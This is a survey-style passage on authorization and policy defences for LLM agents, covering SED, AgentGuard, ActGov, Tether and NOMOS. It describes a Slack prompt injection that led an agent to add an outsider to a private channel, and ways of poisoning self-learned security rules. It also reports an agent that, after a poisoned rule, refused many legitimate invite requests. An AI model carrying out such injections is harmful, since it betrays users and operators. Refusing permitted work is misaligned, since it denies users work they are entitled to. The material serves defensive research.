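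In Zhu and Wang's tests, no unsafe action took effect in 306 complete runs with language models. But the gateway accepted an unsafe action in 9.1% to 27.3% of the cases that involved an attack or a mismatch with the request, depending on the model. All of these actions were drafts awaiting review, so safety depended on the reviewer noticing the problem. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter processing of the certificates to the recorded runs, it removed these cases, but substantially fewer tasks were completed. They wrote that processing after seeing the failures, and they also wrote the tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to other systems.

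Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) present *AgentGuard* as attribute-based access control for agents. It combines rules, checks by a language model and human review. The rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments, the destination and the session history, and they can allow a call, deny it or send it for review. This combination covers more situations than rules alone. But when a language model judges whether a call is dangerous, its answer is much closer to a verdict than to a fact used in applying a rule, so a proof about the rules would not cover those calls. The paper describes the software and how to install it, but reports no measurements of security or task completion.

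### Rules that a system learns from attacks

Some defences write new rules after deployment. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews what the agent did in each task. If a language model judges the episode harmful, SED writes a general rule and retrieves it for similar tasks later. Noor and Jiang (2026) investigated whether an attacker could exploit this process in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

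The researchers' direct attempts to corrupt the system failed. They tried to get an injected instruction copied into a stored rule, to bury a useful rule under irrelevant ones, and to trick the system into merging rules into an unsafe one. They also planted forged logs and receipts describing harm that had not happened, but these did not fool the judging model in any of ten cases. When they split a harmful action into steps that looked harmless, the model recognised all three examples.

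In a real attack, the researchers hid an instruction in Slack content that the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified the episode as harmful. But SED often wrote a general rule against adding or inviting people, when it should have written one to ignore membership requests that come from untrusted content.

Afterwards, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 when SED had not learned from this attack. It refused at least one of these requests in each of the ten repetitions, but completed every unrelated task. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so a security test would have found nothing wrong.

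The rule harmed legitimate work because it specified the action but not who had asked for it, so it treated a colleague's request and the attacker's instruction alike. The purchasing assistant could learn a similar rule from one forged invoice with a new account number. Refusing all payments to new accounts would stop the next forgery, but it would also block payments to every supplier that had really changed banks. A competitor or a vandal could cause this damage without receiving a payment.

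The attack works only if the agent first obeys the injected instruction. Noor and Jiang saw the effect with Nemotron and, less consistently, with gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The same damage can occur without an attacker, because the judging model sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, and they studied only one defence.

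Two repairs let the agent complete many of the legitimate requests that the rules had blocked. With Nemotron, the share it completed rose from 52% in a second set of poisoned runs to 82% when the model that writes the rules was given a similar but legitimate example alongside the attack. The share rose to 88% when each new rule was instead tested against automatically generated legitimate requests and narrowed if it would block them. Some failures remained even when the rule had the right exception, because the agent's model applied the exception too cautiously. A policy engine that evaluated the same exception over reliable attributes would avoid this error.

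The solver checks in ActGov and Progent would not by themselves catch a rule such as a ban on all payments to recently changed accounts. A new prohibition cannot violate an assertion that certain calls must never run. Progent would even count it as a safe revision, because it only shrinks the set of allowed calls, although there the damage would end with the task. To catch such a rule, the company has to state what must remain possible, for example that payments of up to 500 euros to known, unflagged suppliers still run. A solver can check that property just as easily, and the ban would fail the check.

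### Whether such systems count as formally verified

The argument for calling ActGov formally verified is that every proof about software rests on assumptions. The results for Cedar assume a correct solver and complete data, yet they are still proofs. ActGov's solver check can rule out unforeseen interactions between rules that would violate an assertion, which people might miss when reading or testing the rules. ActGov also confines the uncertain part to a few fields with known values, which a company can log, audit and test separately. That is harder when a model decides whether a call looks safe.

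*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) shows that the gap between facts and rules exists even when no language model extracts the facts. The system runs each command of a coding agent in isolation, observes which files and network connections it uses, and checks the results against a policy whose properties developers can prove in Lean. The guarantees depend on a "semantic contract", the assumption that the software correctly translates these observations into the facts the policy reads.

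Tether's translation is designed to err towards caution. If a program reads a secret file and then writes another file, Tether treats the second file as secret, even if the program copied nothing from the first. On two benchmarks, it stopped every attack within its scope and raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of an action. A language model can try to judge meaning, but nobody can predict whether its errors will make the tier stricter or more lenient.

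The label is open to objection because attackers can influence the extracted facts much more easily than they can influence the solver. The model may also make most of the decision when it fills in the extracted field. If the company's only rule were "run the payment if the model finds that it serves the user's request", a proof that no payment runs without that finding would be valid but almost useless.

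Rules can also misstate what the company meant, whether or not a model is used at run time. In a test of NOMOS, the written policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, and no structural check caught the error. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

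Zhang and colleagues describe ActGov as a "formally verified authorization framework". That description fits the fixed rules but not the whole path from an email to a decision, because there is no proof that the records the language model extracts match the real situation. ActGov does avoid one common source of error by using the same records in the proof and at run time.

A company can get a stronger guarantee by letting extracted facts make a tier stricter but never milder. It could add this rule to the invoice rules:

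| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| R5 | The model has not found that the payment serves the clerk's request | Wait for human approval |

Let g be the model's finding, P the original policy and P₅ the policy with R5 added. Because the strictest tier wins and payments that match no rule already wait, a solver can prove that

P₅(c, a, g) ≥ P(c, a)

for every call c, every attribute record a and every value of g. An attacker who controls g completely can only cancel the extra protection or cause needless reviews, and every property that limits automatic payments under R1 to R4 still holds. The company gives up some convenience in return, since the model's finding can never release a payment that would otherwise wait for a person.
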